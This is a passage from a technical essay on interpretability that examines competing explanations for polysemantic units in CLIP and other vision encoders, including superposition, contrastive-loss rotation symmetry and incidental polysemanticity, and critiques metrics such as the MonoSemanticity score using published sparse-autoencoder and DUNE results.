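These figures fit the explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that a coordinate active for many images will cover many categories regardless of its gradients. The correlation between activity and consistency was stronger than either of the others, at −0.86 to −0.91. When activity is held fixed, a rough calculation from the reported figures gives partial correlations of only −0.08 to 0.16 between gradient variability and consistency, so gradient variability seems to explain little that frequency of activation doesn't already.

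Cui and colleagues' remedy worked better than this evidence would suggest. They added a learned gate that can switch off each coordinate for a given image, with a penalty for keeping many of them on. Consistency on ImageNet-100 rose from 15 to 36 percent, and a linear classifier's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 70.4 percent. However, consistency was only 12 percent with another version of the gate, so the details of training matter a great deal. Because the gate also makes the embedding more selective, its success does not show that conflicting gradients caused the mixing.

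A sky coordinate is also a questionable example of mixing. It responds to birds and planes, but it has one meaning, and it looks polysemantic only to someone who sorts pictures by their main object. The conflict may also be weaker in CLIP, which matches a bird photograph with a caption. If the caption mentions only the bird, training on that pair does little to make the model represent the sky.

### Can one vector meet every demand?

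Rotation does not change the relationships between embeddings. Two other geometric arguments concern those relationships, and neither requires more concepts than dimensions.

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that no space like CLIP's can represent basic image content correctly and also represent which attribute belongs to which object, where objects are, or what is negated. They assume that embeddings have length 1, that cosine similarity is the only way to compare them, and that there are no more object concepts than dimensions.

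Their argument about attributes has two steps. First, an image of a car and a ball should be close to both concepts and far from all others, and the best position for it is the sum of the car and ball embeddings, rescaled to length 1. Second, making an object red should change its embedding only slightly, since a red car must stay closer to a black car than to a ball. They take this small change to lie along the embedding of the word "red". Apart from the scale, an image of a red car and a black ball is then

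$$(1-\delta)(\text{car} + \text{ball}) + p\,\text{red} + q\,\text{black}$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are small numbers. An image of a black car and a red ball has exactly the same sum, because addition does not record which color went with which object.

Kang and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for their stated conditions, which are inequalities. One requires the car-and-ball image to be closer to "car" than to any absent object. Many positions satisfy these inequalities, but the proof covers only the one that maximizes a particular score. A model with one spare dimension could set it to a small positive number for the first pairing and a small negative number for the second. The two images would then have different embeddings, and the inequalities about content and attributes would still hold. Kang and colleagues show that their result holds under random disturbances, but this disturbance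 depends systematically on the pairing.

CLIP does perform badly on such tasks. Kang and colleagues report that ViT-B/32 scored 22 percent on a test of matching attributes to objects, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. But *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* locates the failure in comparisons between images and text. If the two pairings had identical embeddings, comparisons within images would fail too.

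The argument has limited bearing on mixed units. It explains how a vector for a whole picture can record which things are present but not how they are arranged, even if every concept has its own axis. But it doesn't explain why one coordinate would respond to both ships and cars when they appear in separate pictures.

### Concepts that no caption mentions

The second argument describes a more serious kind of mixing. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of CLIP, all concepts missing from the captions get the same text embedding.

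Their model fixes the image embeddings and lets the text embedding of each concept move freely. It penalizes the squared length of the text embeddings instead of fixing their length as CLIP does. Suppose no caption mentions either "yawl" or "gazebo". Then neither has a matching image, and both appear in the loss only as wrong answers, in exactly the same way. Swapping their embeddings therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The penalty ensures that there is only one best solution, so the swap must leave that solution unchanged too, and the two embeddings must be equal. For a simplified linear version of the loss, both point directly away from the average image embedding.

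No rotation can undo this kind of mixing. If two text embeddings are identical, they have the same coordinates in every basis, so no decoder can distinguish them. This mixing is also not superposition, because superposition requires that the features be recoverable.

CLIP itself is unlikely to behave so neatly. It computes text embeddings from the words, so "yawl" and "gazebo" would probably differ because their spellings do. The wrong answers in CLIP's loss are other captions from the same batch, so the loss does not push a concept that appears in no caption away from anything. Because the simplified model holds the image embeddings fixed, the result does not imply that photographs of the two things activate the same units. A weaker point, close to the data account, still applies to CLIP. The loss can separate concepts in text only as far as the captions provide a training signal for doing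 so.

### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, although the model compares them directly. Researchers call this separation the modality gap and usually measure it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

Part of the explanation is that the loss does not penalize a gap as such. Take any set of embeddings and give each one an extra coordinate, with value $g$ for images and $-g$ for text, shrinking the rest to keep the length at 1:

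$$u' = \left(\sqrt{1-g^2}\;u,\; g\right), \qquad v' = \left(\sqrt{1-g^2}\;v,\; -g\right)$$

$$u'\cdot v' = (1-g^2)\,u\cdot v - g^2$$

The loss compares similarities with one another, so subtracting $g^2$ from all of them does not change it. A lower temperature compensates for the factor $1-g^2$, at least until the temperature reaches the minimum of 0.01 that OpenAI allowed. Images and text can therefore be far apart without increasing the loss.

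Low temperatures also seem to create the gap. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no difference between images and text to separate their embeddings. The encoders had the same design and starting weights, so their embeddings overlapped at first. At a temperature of 0.01, the embeddings still separated immediately. Mager and colleagues trace this to the loss, which compares each embedding only with outputs of the other encoder. One encoder can therefore reduce its similarity to wrong matches by moving all its embeddings away together. Including mismatched pairs from the same encoder reduced the gap.

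Crowding does not appear to be the cause. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports training four CLIP-style models with embeddings of 64 to 512 dimensions. The gap stayed between 0.34 and 0.35 in all four, with no trend.

The gap has little to do with why a coordinate mixes ships and cars. To the extent that it is a constant shift, it adds the same amount to a coordinate for every image, so the same images still activate that coordinate most. The gap matters more when researchers compare activations between images and text. For example, some sparse autoencoder latents respond to only one of the two.

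The contrastive loss may also contribute to mixing indirectly, by limiting how much of the embedding space is used. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that adding loss terms to spread the embeddings out reduced the gap and made the embeddings vary along more dimensions. If the standard loss leaves some dimensions almost unused, concepts may be more crowded than the width of the embedding suggests. That would strengthen the case for superposition, but the experiment did not measure whether mixing decreased.

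### Is CLIP different from other vision encoders?

An ordinary classifier can have the same rotation symmetry as a contrastive model. It scores each category by the dot product of an image's features with a vector for that category, and rotating both together leaves the scores unchanged. The symmetry disappears if a ReLU comes just before the final layer, as it does in standard ResNet classifiers. If this account is right, how cleanly units separate concepts should therefore depend more on the architecture than on the loss.

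The available comparisons cannot test this prediction. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined DINO, an encoder that learns from images without captions or mismatched pairs. Its raw embedding coordinates scored higher than sparse-autoencoder latents on a measure of monosemanticity, but lower on how well a written explanation predicts a unit's activations. The images were bird photographs, so they contained few unrelated objects that a single coordinate could respond to.

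Captions may also make some units look more mixed by giving them more abstract meanings. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a CLIP latent that responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, a later version of DINO, the same pictures activated several latents for visual details such as crumpled metal. Someone labeling the CLIP latent by object would list cars and planes, although "accident" covers both.

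*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites a larger experiment in which people judged 80 units from each of nine vision and vision-language models. More capable models were not necessarily more interpretable. However, superposition may affect the neurons of some models more than others, so comparing individual neurons can hide differences in how well the models represent concepts. A cleaner test would be to train two encoders with the same architecture and images but different losses, then compare each encoder's coordinates with random rotations of its embeddings.

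### Neurons, and the role of the optimizer

The rotation in the proof changes only the two final maps. It leaves the neurons inside the encoders unchanged, and their nonlinear functions rule out a similar rotation of the neurons themselves. The symmetry therefore explains mixed embedding coordinates but not the neuron for boats and cars. Some other parts of a transformer do have such a symmetry, such as attention heads, which compute attention from dot products between two sets of vectors. Both sets can be rotated together without changing the dot products.

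Even for embedding coordinates, a model may have preferred axes when the loss has none, because the optimizer may introduce them. Plain gradient descent does not introduce any, since if it starts from a rotated copy of the weights, it follows a rotated copy of the same path. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves this for stochastic gradient descent. But OpenAI trained CLIP with Adam, which may favor certain axes because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

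Adam's first step shows the difference. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1). Adam divides each entry by its own size, so both weights move by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1) if we ignore the overall sign. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78), and Adam again moves in the direction (1, 1). Rotating that step back to the original axes gives (1.41, 0) instead of (1, 1).

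These differences persist through training. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that were identical except for a rotation inside each attention head. With Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56 percent. Singh studied losses that depend on two matrices only through their product. CLIP's loss depends on its final maps in nearly the same way, since $u\cdot v = x^\top W_I^\top W_T\,y$, so Adam could favor some orientations of CLIP's embedding over others.

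It is unclear whether Adam favors coordinates with clear meanings. It treats all coordinates alike, so it has no bias toward coordinate 212 over coordinate 213, but it could still be biased toward directions along an axis over directions between axes. It could also have the opposite bias, because steps of equal size in every coordinate tend to spread a change across many of them. Singh measured which solutions the optimizers reached, not whether single coordinates had clear meanings. Training the same CLIP model with Adam and with an optimizer whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes, such as Muon, would show whether the optimizer affects how concepts line up with the coordinates.

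## The accident account: initialization and training dynamics

Training starts from random weights, which vary with the random seed used to generate them. The accident account attributes some mixing of concepts to these starting weights. By chance, one neuron begins slightly more responsive than the others to two unrelated concepts. Training strengthens both responses, so the neuron comes to represent both concepts while other neurons go unused. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this "incidental polysemanticity". Unlike superposition, it can occur even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

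### How a slight lead becomes permanent

The team's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the mechanism in a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many neurons as features. Each training input contains exactly one feature, which the network must reproduce. If $w_i$ is the list of weights connecting feature $i$ to the $m$ neurons, the loss is

$$L = \sum_i\Big[(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda\lVert w_i\rVert_1\Big]$$

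The first term favors directions of length 1, and the second penalizes pairs of directions at an acute angle. The third is a sparsity penalty, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty is smaller when a feature is on one neuron, since (1, 0) has a sum of 1 and (0.707, 0.707) has a sum of about 1.41.

If we ignore interference and constant factors, each nonzero weight changes at the rate

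$$\frac{d|w_{ik}|}{dt} = (1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,\big(|w_{ik}|-\theta\big), \qquad \theta = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2}$$

Weights above the threshold $\theta$ grow, and those below it shrink. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on three neurons and $\lambda$ is 0.12. The threshold is then 0.4, so the first two weights grow and the third shrinks. As the weight vector gets longer, the threshold rises above the second weight, which then shrinks too. Only the first weight stays above zero, and it settles at about 0.93.

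Suppose ships and cars both have their largest starting weight on neuron 7. If the two weights have the same sign, the interference term shrinks both, and at least one of the concepts loses the neuron. If they have opposite signs, the ReLU turns their negative inner product into zero. Neuron 7 can then go up for ships and down for cars without adding to the loss, so training does not push them apart, even though every feature could have had a capacity of 1.

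Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. A ReLU neuron whose input is well below zero still outputs zero with a little noise added, so noisy training can favor keeping most neurons off.

### Counting collisions

Any two features have a 1 in $m$ chance of starting with the same leading neuron. With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

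$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ features and $m = 4{,}000$ neurons, the toy model gives about 125 colliding pairs. Only about half have opposite signs, so it predicts about 62 mixed neurons, or roughly $n^2/4m$.

The team tested this formula on networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. It predicts 64 mixed neurons in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest, and the measured counts were fairly close to its predictions. Every weight ended up at zero or close to 1 or −1, so there was little doubt about which features each neuron represented.

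Adding neurons therefore reduces this kind of mixing slowly. Doubling the width only halves the expected number of mixed neurons, and a network with 1,000 features would need 250,000 neurons to bring that number down to one.

The formula also gives the 18 percent that Goh and colleagues found in their sample of CLIP neurons if the layer has 85 features for every 100 neurons. This is not evidence that CLIP works this way, because nobody knows how many features the layer has.

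### What the toy network leaves out

The main objection is that the detailed evidence comes from small, artificial networks. The team acknowledges that the sparsity penalty it used is uncommon in practice and is not the main reason modern networks have preferred axes.

The toy neurons can also have negative activations, unlike neurons with a ReLU, and the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 responds positively to both concepts. The team suggests that two features could instead share a neuron if they never occur in the same context, since the rest of the network could use the context to tell them apart. It sketches a toy model of this case but tests only the version with opposite signs.

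A reader of the preliminary report also objected that no training input contains two features, so opposite signals never cancel. The reader predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together, but agreed that the question needed testing.

A rough calculation suggests that once two concepts share a neuron, they could keep sharing it even if they sometimes appear in the same picture. Turning the car direction slightly toward a spare neuron raises the sparsity penalty in proportion to the turn. The benefit for pictures containing both concepts grows only with the square of the turn, so a small enough turn always increases the total loss. The calculation does not show whether such pairs would form. An early lead can also disappear, as when units change concept during the training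 of Sparse CLIP.

Supporters can reply that if features compete for neurons in this way, even a layer with thousands of spare neurons will contain collisions. Spare neurons therefore do not rule out mixing in CLIP, but the toy experiments do not show that CLIP's features compete in this way.

### Noise and redundant copies

According to another argument, noise encourages mixing because it leads networks to store each concept in several places. Dropout, a common training method, randomly switches off a fraction of the neurons at each step. If it switches off 20 percent and only one neuron responds to ships, the network loses the signal 20 percent of the time. With three such neurons, it loses the signal only 0.8 percent of the time.

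*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) extends this reasoning to whole networks. After $N$ layers with dropout rate $D$, a code without redundancy keeps only $(1-D)^N$ of its capacity, while a code that can correct errors keeps $1-D$ regardless of depth. With 12 layers and 20 percent dropout, the first keeps 7 percent and the second 80 percent.

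Redundancy does not have to mix concepts. If each of 1,000 features has three neurons of its own, they fill 3,000 of the 4,000 neurons without overlapping. If each needed five, they would require 5,000, so some would have to share. Noise can thus create a shortage of neurons in a layer that seemed to have plenty, which makes this argument similar to the one from superposition.

There is fairly good evidence for redundancy, but only weak evidence that it causes mixing. Marshall and Kirchner trained image autoencoders with different amounts of dropout. With more dropout, a few directions generally accounted for more of the variation in a layer's activity, which is what a redundant code would produce. They did not check whether individual neurons responded to more unrelated concepts. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists redundancy as an alternative hypothesis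 for polysemantic neurons.

Lecomte and colleagues' argument depends on noise concentrating each feature on one neuron, while Marshall and Kirchner argue that noise spreads features across neurons. The type of noise may explain the difference, since a small disturbance to every neuron is a different problem from losing some neurons entirely.

### Training again from another seed

If random starting weights determine which concepts share a neuron, training the same model on the same data from another seed should produce different pairs. In the example with 1,000 features, about 62 pairs share a neuron after the first run. Each of those pairs has a 1 in 8,000 chance of sharing a neuron again after the second run, so the expected number of repeated pairs is less than 0.01. Under the data account, many pairs should recur, because both runs use the same data.

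But superposition can also produce different pairs. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their seed. Each network had 64 features but only 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They compared how the two networks in each pair distributed their shared features over their neurons. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, so the two networks stored the same features in different combinations.

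If the pairs change, that would therefore count against the data account, but it would not show whether the cause was accident or superposition. To distinguish those two, researchers would also need to know whether the model had enough capacity to represent each feature separately.

Finding the same pairs across seeds would not rule out every explanation based on training dynamics either. For example, Goh and colleagues suggested that CLIP may have linked Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip early in training. Their similar spellings don't depend on the seed, so the same link could form in any run.

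### Which neurons recur?

Researchers have compared neurons across training runs since at least 2015, when *Convergent Learning* tested whether the units of one image classifier could be matched one-to-one with those of another trained from a different initialization. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu et al., 2018) found that corresponding convolutional layers were less similar than researchers commonly expected. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models. These neurons usually had clear interpretations.

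*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for matching units across eight vision models, including a ResNet version of CLIP. The method runs the same images through two models and correlates the activations of each unit in one model with those of each unit in the other, at each image position. It keeps pairs in which each unit is among the other's closest matches. The study typically found about 50 shared concepts per dataset, such as heads, hands and the outlines of objects. It did not test whether the unmatched units responded to unrelated concepts.

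Some of the same researchers later did. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons in OpenCLIP, a family of openly released CLIP models, with neurons in image generators. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where it responded, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. For each model size, they tested five sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 unmatched ones. As models got larger, the share judged to respond to a single feature rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones.

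In a separate test, the judge used a neuron's top images to predict which of ten new images would activate that neuron. It was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A simple model by Dravid and colleagues shows why mixed neurons would be hard to match. Suppose two neurons in different models both respond to ships, but each also responds to other things that the other neuron ignores. If $s$ and $s'$ are the ratios of ship-related variance to all other variance in the two neurons, their correlation is

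$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

If ships account for 90 percent of the variance in each of two neurons, the neurons have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation is only 0.5 between a neuron for ships and cars and a neuron for ships and violins if ships account for half of the variance in each.

These results suggest that neurons that respond to one concept recur across models more often than mixed ones, as the accident account predicts. But Dravid and colleagues explain the results by superposition. In their explanation, the most useful features get their own neurons, and the rest share neurons in ways that differ between models. They do not try to determine what causes the sharing.

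The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of random seeds, because OpenCLIP and the image generators differ in their data, training objectives and design. A CLIP neuron for a city's name might have one clear meaning and still have no counterpart in an image generator. A neuron that responds weakly to many things could look mixed and fail to match, even if training never assigned it two particular concepts. The study doesn't report whether the matched neurons that the judge called mixed had the same mixture in both models.

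### The same concepts in different combinations

Two models may represent the same concepts with different neurons. Longon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks that differed only in their starting seed. In the deeper layers, the networks matched better when compared by their autoencoder latents than by their neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar improvement when comparing existing vision encoders, including CLIP and DINO.

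This is expected if training reliably finds many of the same concepts but distributes them over neurons differently each time. It fits both the accident account and superposition. The comparison also depends on the autoencoders, which are themselves randomly initialized. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries of the same size trained from different seeds and found matches for 91.8 percent of latents in dictionaries with 512 latents, but only 54.5 percent in those with 32,768.

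A more direct test would be to train the same CLIP model several times, changing only the random seed, and check whether concepts that share a neuron in one run also share one in other runs more often than equally common pairs do. None of these studies did this.

The preliminary report proposes an experiment on a single trained model. Researchers would duplicate a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies to keep the output unchanged, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training. Ideally, each copy would take over one concept. But if the model followed the toy network's rules, each concept would settle on one of the copies independently. The two concepts would then separate only about half the time, so researchers might have to repeat the procedure.

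Even if adding neurons separated the concepts, it could have done so by providing extra room rather than by undoing an accident. Researchers could control for this by deleting an idle neuron for every one they added. The toy model predicts that with 1,000 features and 4,000 neurons, more than 3,000 neurons would be idle, unless they held redundant copies of features.

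## Does mixing disappear when units get more room or a sparsity constraint?

The four accounts differ on what should happen to mixed units when researchers change a model or its training:

| Account | More units | Sparsity or non-negativity at the same width | Different co-occurrence | New random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Mixing falls, and can end once every feature has its own dimension | Features still have to share unless the model drops some | Concepts that start to appear together stop sharing | Different pairs share |
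| Data | Mixing falls, because associated concepts share only when dimensions are short | Associated concepts may share more | Different pairs share | Many of the same pairs share |
| Contrastive loss | No change if nothing favors the axes | Mixing falls | No particular effect | Different mixtures |
| Accident | Mixing falls slowly, by half for each doubling of width | Non-negativity rules out pairs with opposite signs, but a sparsity penalty can cause sharing | Little effect unless the concepts often appear together | Different pairs share |

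Sparsity could lead associated concepts to share units more, because using a single unit for cakes and candles activates one unit instead of two. It could also cause accidental sharing by concentrating each feature on one neuron, as in the toy network of Lecomte and colleagues.

The available evidence concerns width and sparsity, because nobody appears to have tested the last two columns on CLIP's units. Most of this evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which re-express CLIP's activations without changing CLIP itself.

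### Rewriting CLIP's activations

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's ViT-L/14, using pictures from ImageNet. They used the class token's vector after each of four layers (1,024 entries) and the final embedding (768 entries). Their dictionaries ranged from the same width as the layer to 64 times as wide.

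They used two designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in a batch, so that each image has $K$ active latents on average, where $K$ is usually 20. Matryoshka adds a nested structure, in which the first few groups of latents must also reconstruct the activations on their own.

To compare latents with the original units, Pach and colleagues devised the MonoSemanticity score. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, acts as a judge of how similar two images are. If $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to the judge, and $a_n$ is the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

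$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. A latent that responds only to koalas scores about 0.9, because pictures of koalas look alike. A latent that responds to both phones and rulers should score lower.

The researchers checked the score against human judgement. They showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 pairs of units, the majority of three answers agreed with the score 79.0 percent of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7 percent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5 percent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (A table in the appendix gives 100 percent for the largest differences.)

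Latents scored far higher than the original units, even when the autoencoder was no wider than the original layer. The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best latent at the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and autoencoder design. In the final embedding, about 90 percent of the latents in the same-width Matryoshka autoencoder scored higher than the original coordinates. That autoencoder reconstructed 66.8 percent of the variance in the embeddings.

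Adding latents improved the average score for the final embedding from 0.16 at the original width to 0.23 at four times that width, but the score fell to 0.13 at 64 times. The number of latents above any given score still grew, because the wider dictionaries had many more latents.

### What a gain at equal width implies

A reduction in mixing when 768 coordinates are replaced with 768 latents suggests that some of the mixing came from the choice of axes. If crowding were the only cause, the replacement should not help, because there would still be too few units for the concepts. But when ships and cars have perpendicular directions that lie between the axes, a dictionary can give each its own latent without adding units.

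The contrastive-loss account predicts this for the final embedding. A similar argument applies to the class token's vector between layers, whose entries also have no activation function. Pach and colleagues call all these units neurons, but they did not study the MLP neurons inside CLIP, where mixing is harder to explain.

Crowding could still be one cause. The same-width autoencoder lost a third of the variance, so it may have given the most common features a latent each and left out the rest. Each latent also stays at zero below a cutoff, which filters out weak interference from overlapping features. A simple change of axes could not do this.

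### What the score rewards

The formula printed in the study divides by the number of image pairs, $N(N-1)$, instead of the total weight used above. A latent active on a fraction $f$ of images could then score at most about $f^2$. When 20 of 768 latents are active per image, $f$ averages 0.026, and since $f^2$ is never larger than $f$, the average score could not exceed 0.026. Pach and colleagues report an average of 0.16, so they must have used a different divisor, most likely the total weight, as in the weighted average their text describes. Their published code should show which divisor they used.

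A more serious problem is that the score is low even for a coherent unit if its activations are rarely near the bottom of its range. Suppose 50 out of 50,000 images show ships, ships have an average similarity of 0.7, and all other pairs of images have a similarity of 0.0135. A latent with an activation of 1 for ships and 0 for everything else scores 0.7. A unit with a rescaled activation of 1 for ships and 0.5 for everything else scores 0.0135, because pairs of ships make up only about four millionths of the total weight. Both have the same top images, and a person would find them equally coherent.

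CLIP's original units are of the second kind, because they take positive and negative values and most images fall in the middle of the range. Their scores averaged 0.0135 in every layer and barely varied between units. When Pach and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model as the judge, the average rose to 0.48. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that pairs of images have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 in DINOv3. The original units' scores therefore seem to reflect how similar images are on average in the judge model, whatever those units encode.

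The contrast between 0.01 and 0.57 to 0.86 does not measure how mixed the original units are. The 90 percent figure shows only that, for most latents, the images that activate them are more alike than random images. A fairer control would set all but each original unit's largest activations to zero, so that the unit was active as often as a latent, and then score it again.

A score near 1 can also be misleading. If a latent is active on only two images, its score is the similarity between them, so two nearly identical photographs give a score of about 1. In the dictionaries 64 times as wide as the layer, the best latent scored 1.00 in every layer with both designs, while the worst scored between −0.10 and −0.14. Scores based on very few images would show this kind of spread in both directions.

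Even a clearly mixed latent can score well above the average for random pairs. Filus and Pokuciński describe one from an autoencoder for DINOv3 that responded to animals, textures, boats and food, yet scored about 0.3. They propose a score that needs no outside judge and treats two images as similar if a large share of the latents active on either image are active on both. This removes the judge's bias, but the result then depends partly on the autoencoder being evaluated. Their score would also penalize a latent for the color yellow, because yellow things often have little else in common.

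The user study does not resolve these problems, because people saw only the images with the strongest responses, while weaker responses also affect the score. On the final embedding, same-width latents scored about 0.15 higher on average than the original coordinates. When two scores differed by 0.1 to 0.2, people agreed with the score only 66 percent of the time.

### Changing sparsity alone

Comparing one autoencoder with another avoids the problem of units that are rarely near zero. In the same-width autoencoders, Pach and colleagues found that stricter sparsity gave higher scores but worse reconstruction:

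| Active latents per image ($K$) | Average MonoSemanticity score | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

(A caption describes these autoencoders as 16 times as wide as the layer, but the figures match the same-width one.)

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. With 50 of 768 latents active per image, the average latent responds to 6.5 percent of images, equivalent to about 65 ImageNet categories. With one active, the average is about 0.13 percent, or little more than one category. A latent that responds to more images will usually respond to a greater variety of them, whether or not it combines unrelated concepts.

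In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on embeddings from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and other encoders. They fixed the number of active latents by keeping the $k$ largest activations for each image and discarding the rest. The discarded activations do not affect the reconstruction, so nothing normally pushes them toward zero. The researchers added a penalty on these activations, which encourages each latent to respond strongly to an image or hardly at all.

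With 64 active latents per ImageNet image, the penalty raised CLIP's average MonoSemanticity score from 0.464 to 0.505, while the autoencoder still reconstructed 82.4 percent of the variance. The score rose more for an image classifier with 32 active latents, from 0.346 to 0.474. Encouraging sparsity can therefore make latents more coherent without extra width or a loss of information. These results are better evidence than the comparison with the original units, although the penalty may also have changed how activity was divided between common and rare latents.

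Jacquier and colleagues also measured class consistency (the share of a latent's images that come from one category), which they call class purity. For CLIP with 32 active latents, purity rose from 0.22 to 0.28. The average latent was active on 0.39 percent of images, about as many as four categories contain. If all latents were active equally often, none could have a purity above about 0.26. Low purity therefore does not show that the latents combine unrelated concepts. Many may represent things that several categories share, such as blue sky.

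### Splitting a unit by its inputs

A sparse autoencoder learns new units, whereas the DUNE method divides existing ones. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on DINOv2. They studied a layer whose 768 outputs are weighted sums of the activations of 3,072 neurons. For each output, they collected the image regions that activated it most, recorded how much each neuron contributed to the output's response to each region, and grouped responses with similar contributions.

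DUNE then gives each group its own subunit. Connections that matter much more to some groups than to others go only to those groups' subunits, and the rest are split equally among all the subunits. Suppose an output has weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 on neurons for ships, violins and brightness. DUNE could split it into subunits with weights of (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1.5, 0.5). The subunits add up to the original output, so the model behaves exactly as before.

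In one run, DUNE divided 673 of the 768 outputs. A divided output is not necessarily polysemantic, because one concept can reach it by several routes. For example, a unit for the color yellow might receive one input from yellow objects and another from the printed word "yellow".

When Bağcı and colleagues split the connections at random, the subunits did much worse on all three main measures of coherence, so the extra units alone did not account for the improvement. The previous layer must therefore have already separated some of the concepts, which the mixed output then added together.

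This shows where the mixing occurs, but not why. The layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, which could force features to share units. Its outputs also have no activation function, so they would probably be mixed even if the layer had enough units. Captions cannot be the cause, since DINOv2 learned without them.

The study also compares original units with autoencoder latents more fairly, because some of its measures, such as Clarity, use only each unit's strongest images. Clarity is the average similarity between those images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) defines both Clarity and a measure of polysemanticity, which divides the images into two clusters and subtracts the similarity of the clusters' averages from 1.

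Clarity cannot distinguish two narrow concepts from one broad theme. Suppose a unit's 30 strongest images are 15 ships and 15 violins, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between them. Its Clarity is 0.44. A unit with 30 loosely related images has the same Clarity if every pair has a similarity of 0.44. The polysemanticity score is 0.88 for the ships and violins but 0.08 for the broad theme. The MonoSemanticity score is also an average similarity, so it has the same weakness as Clarity.

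Bağcı and colleagues computed both measures for DINOv2. They also had three vision-language models compare sets of top images and choose the more coherent one. In another test, they used a single concept to predict a unit's activations on new images and correlated the predictions with the actual activations. The autoencoders and Semi-NMF, which represents activations as combinations with no negative weights, had eight times as many units as the layer.

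| Units | Comparisons won | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Correlation with prediction | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Basic autoencoder | 35% | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 49% | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 89% |
| Semi-NMF | 78% | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 57% |
| DUNE | 67% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 100% |

The original units did much better here than on the MonoSemanticity score. They won almost as many comparisons as the Matryoshka latents and more than the basic autoencoder's latents. The Matryoshka latents had a clearer advantage when a single concept had to predict all of a unit's activations, including the weak ones. Sparse latents seem to reduce mixing in DINOv2, but by much less than the scores of 0.01 and 0.57 to 0.86 for CLIP suggest. The ranking also depends heavily on the measure, since Semi-NMF won the most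 comparisons but had lower Clarity than the original units.

### Training CLIP with a sparse output

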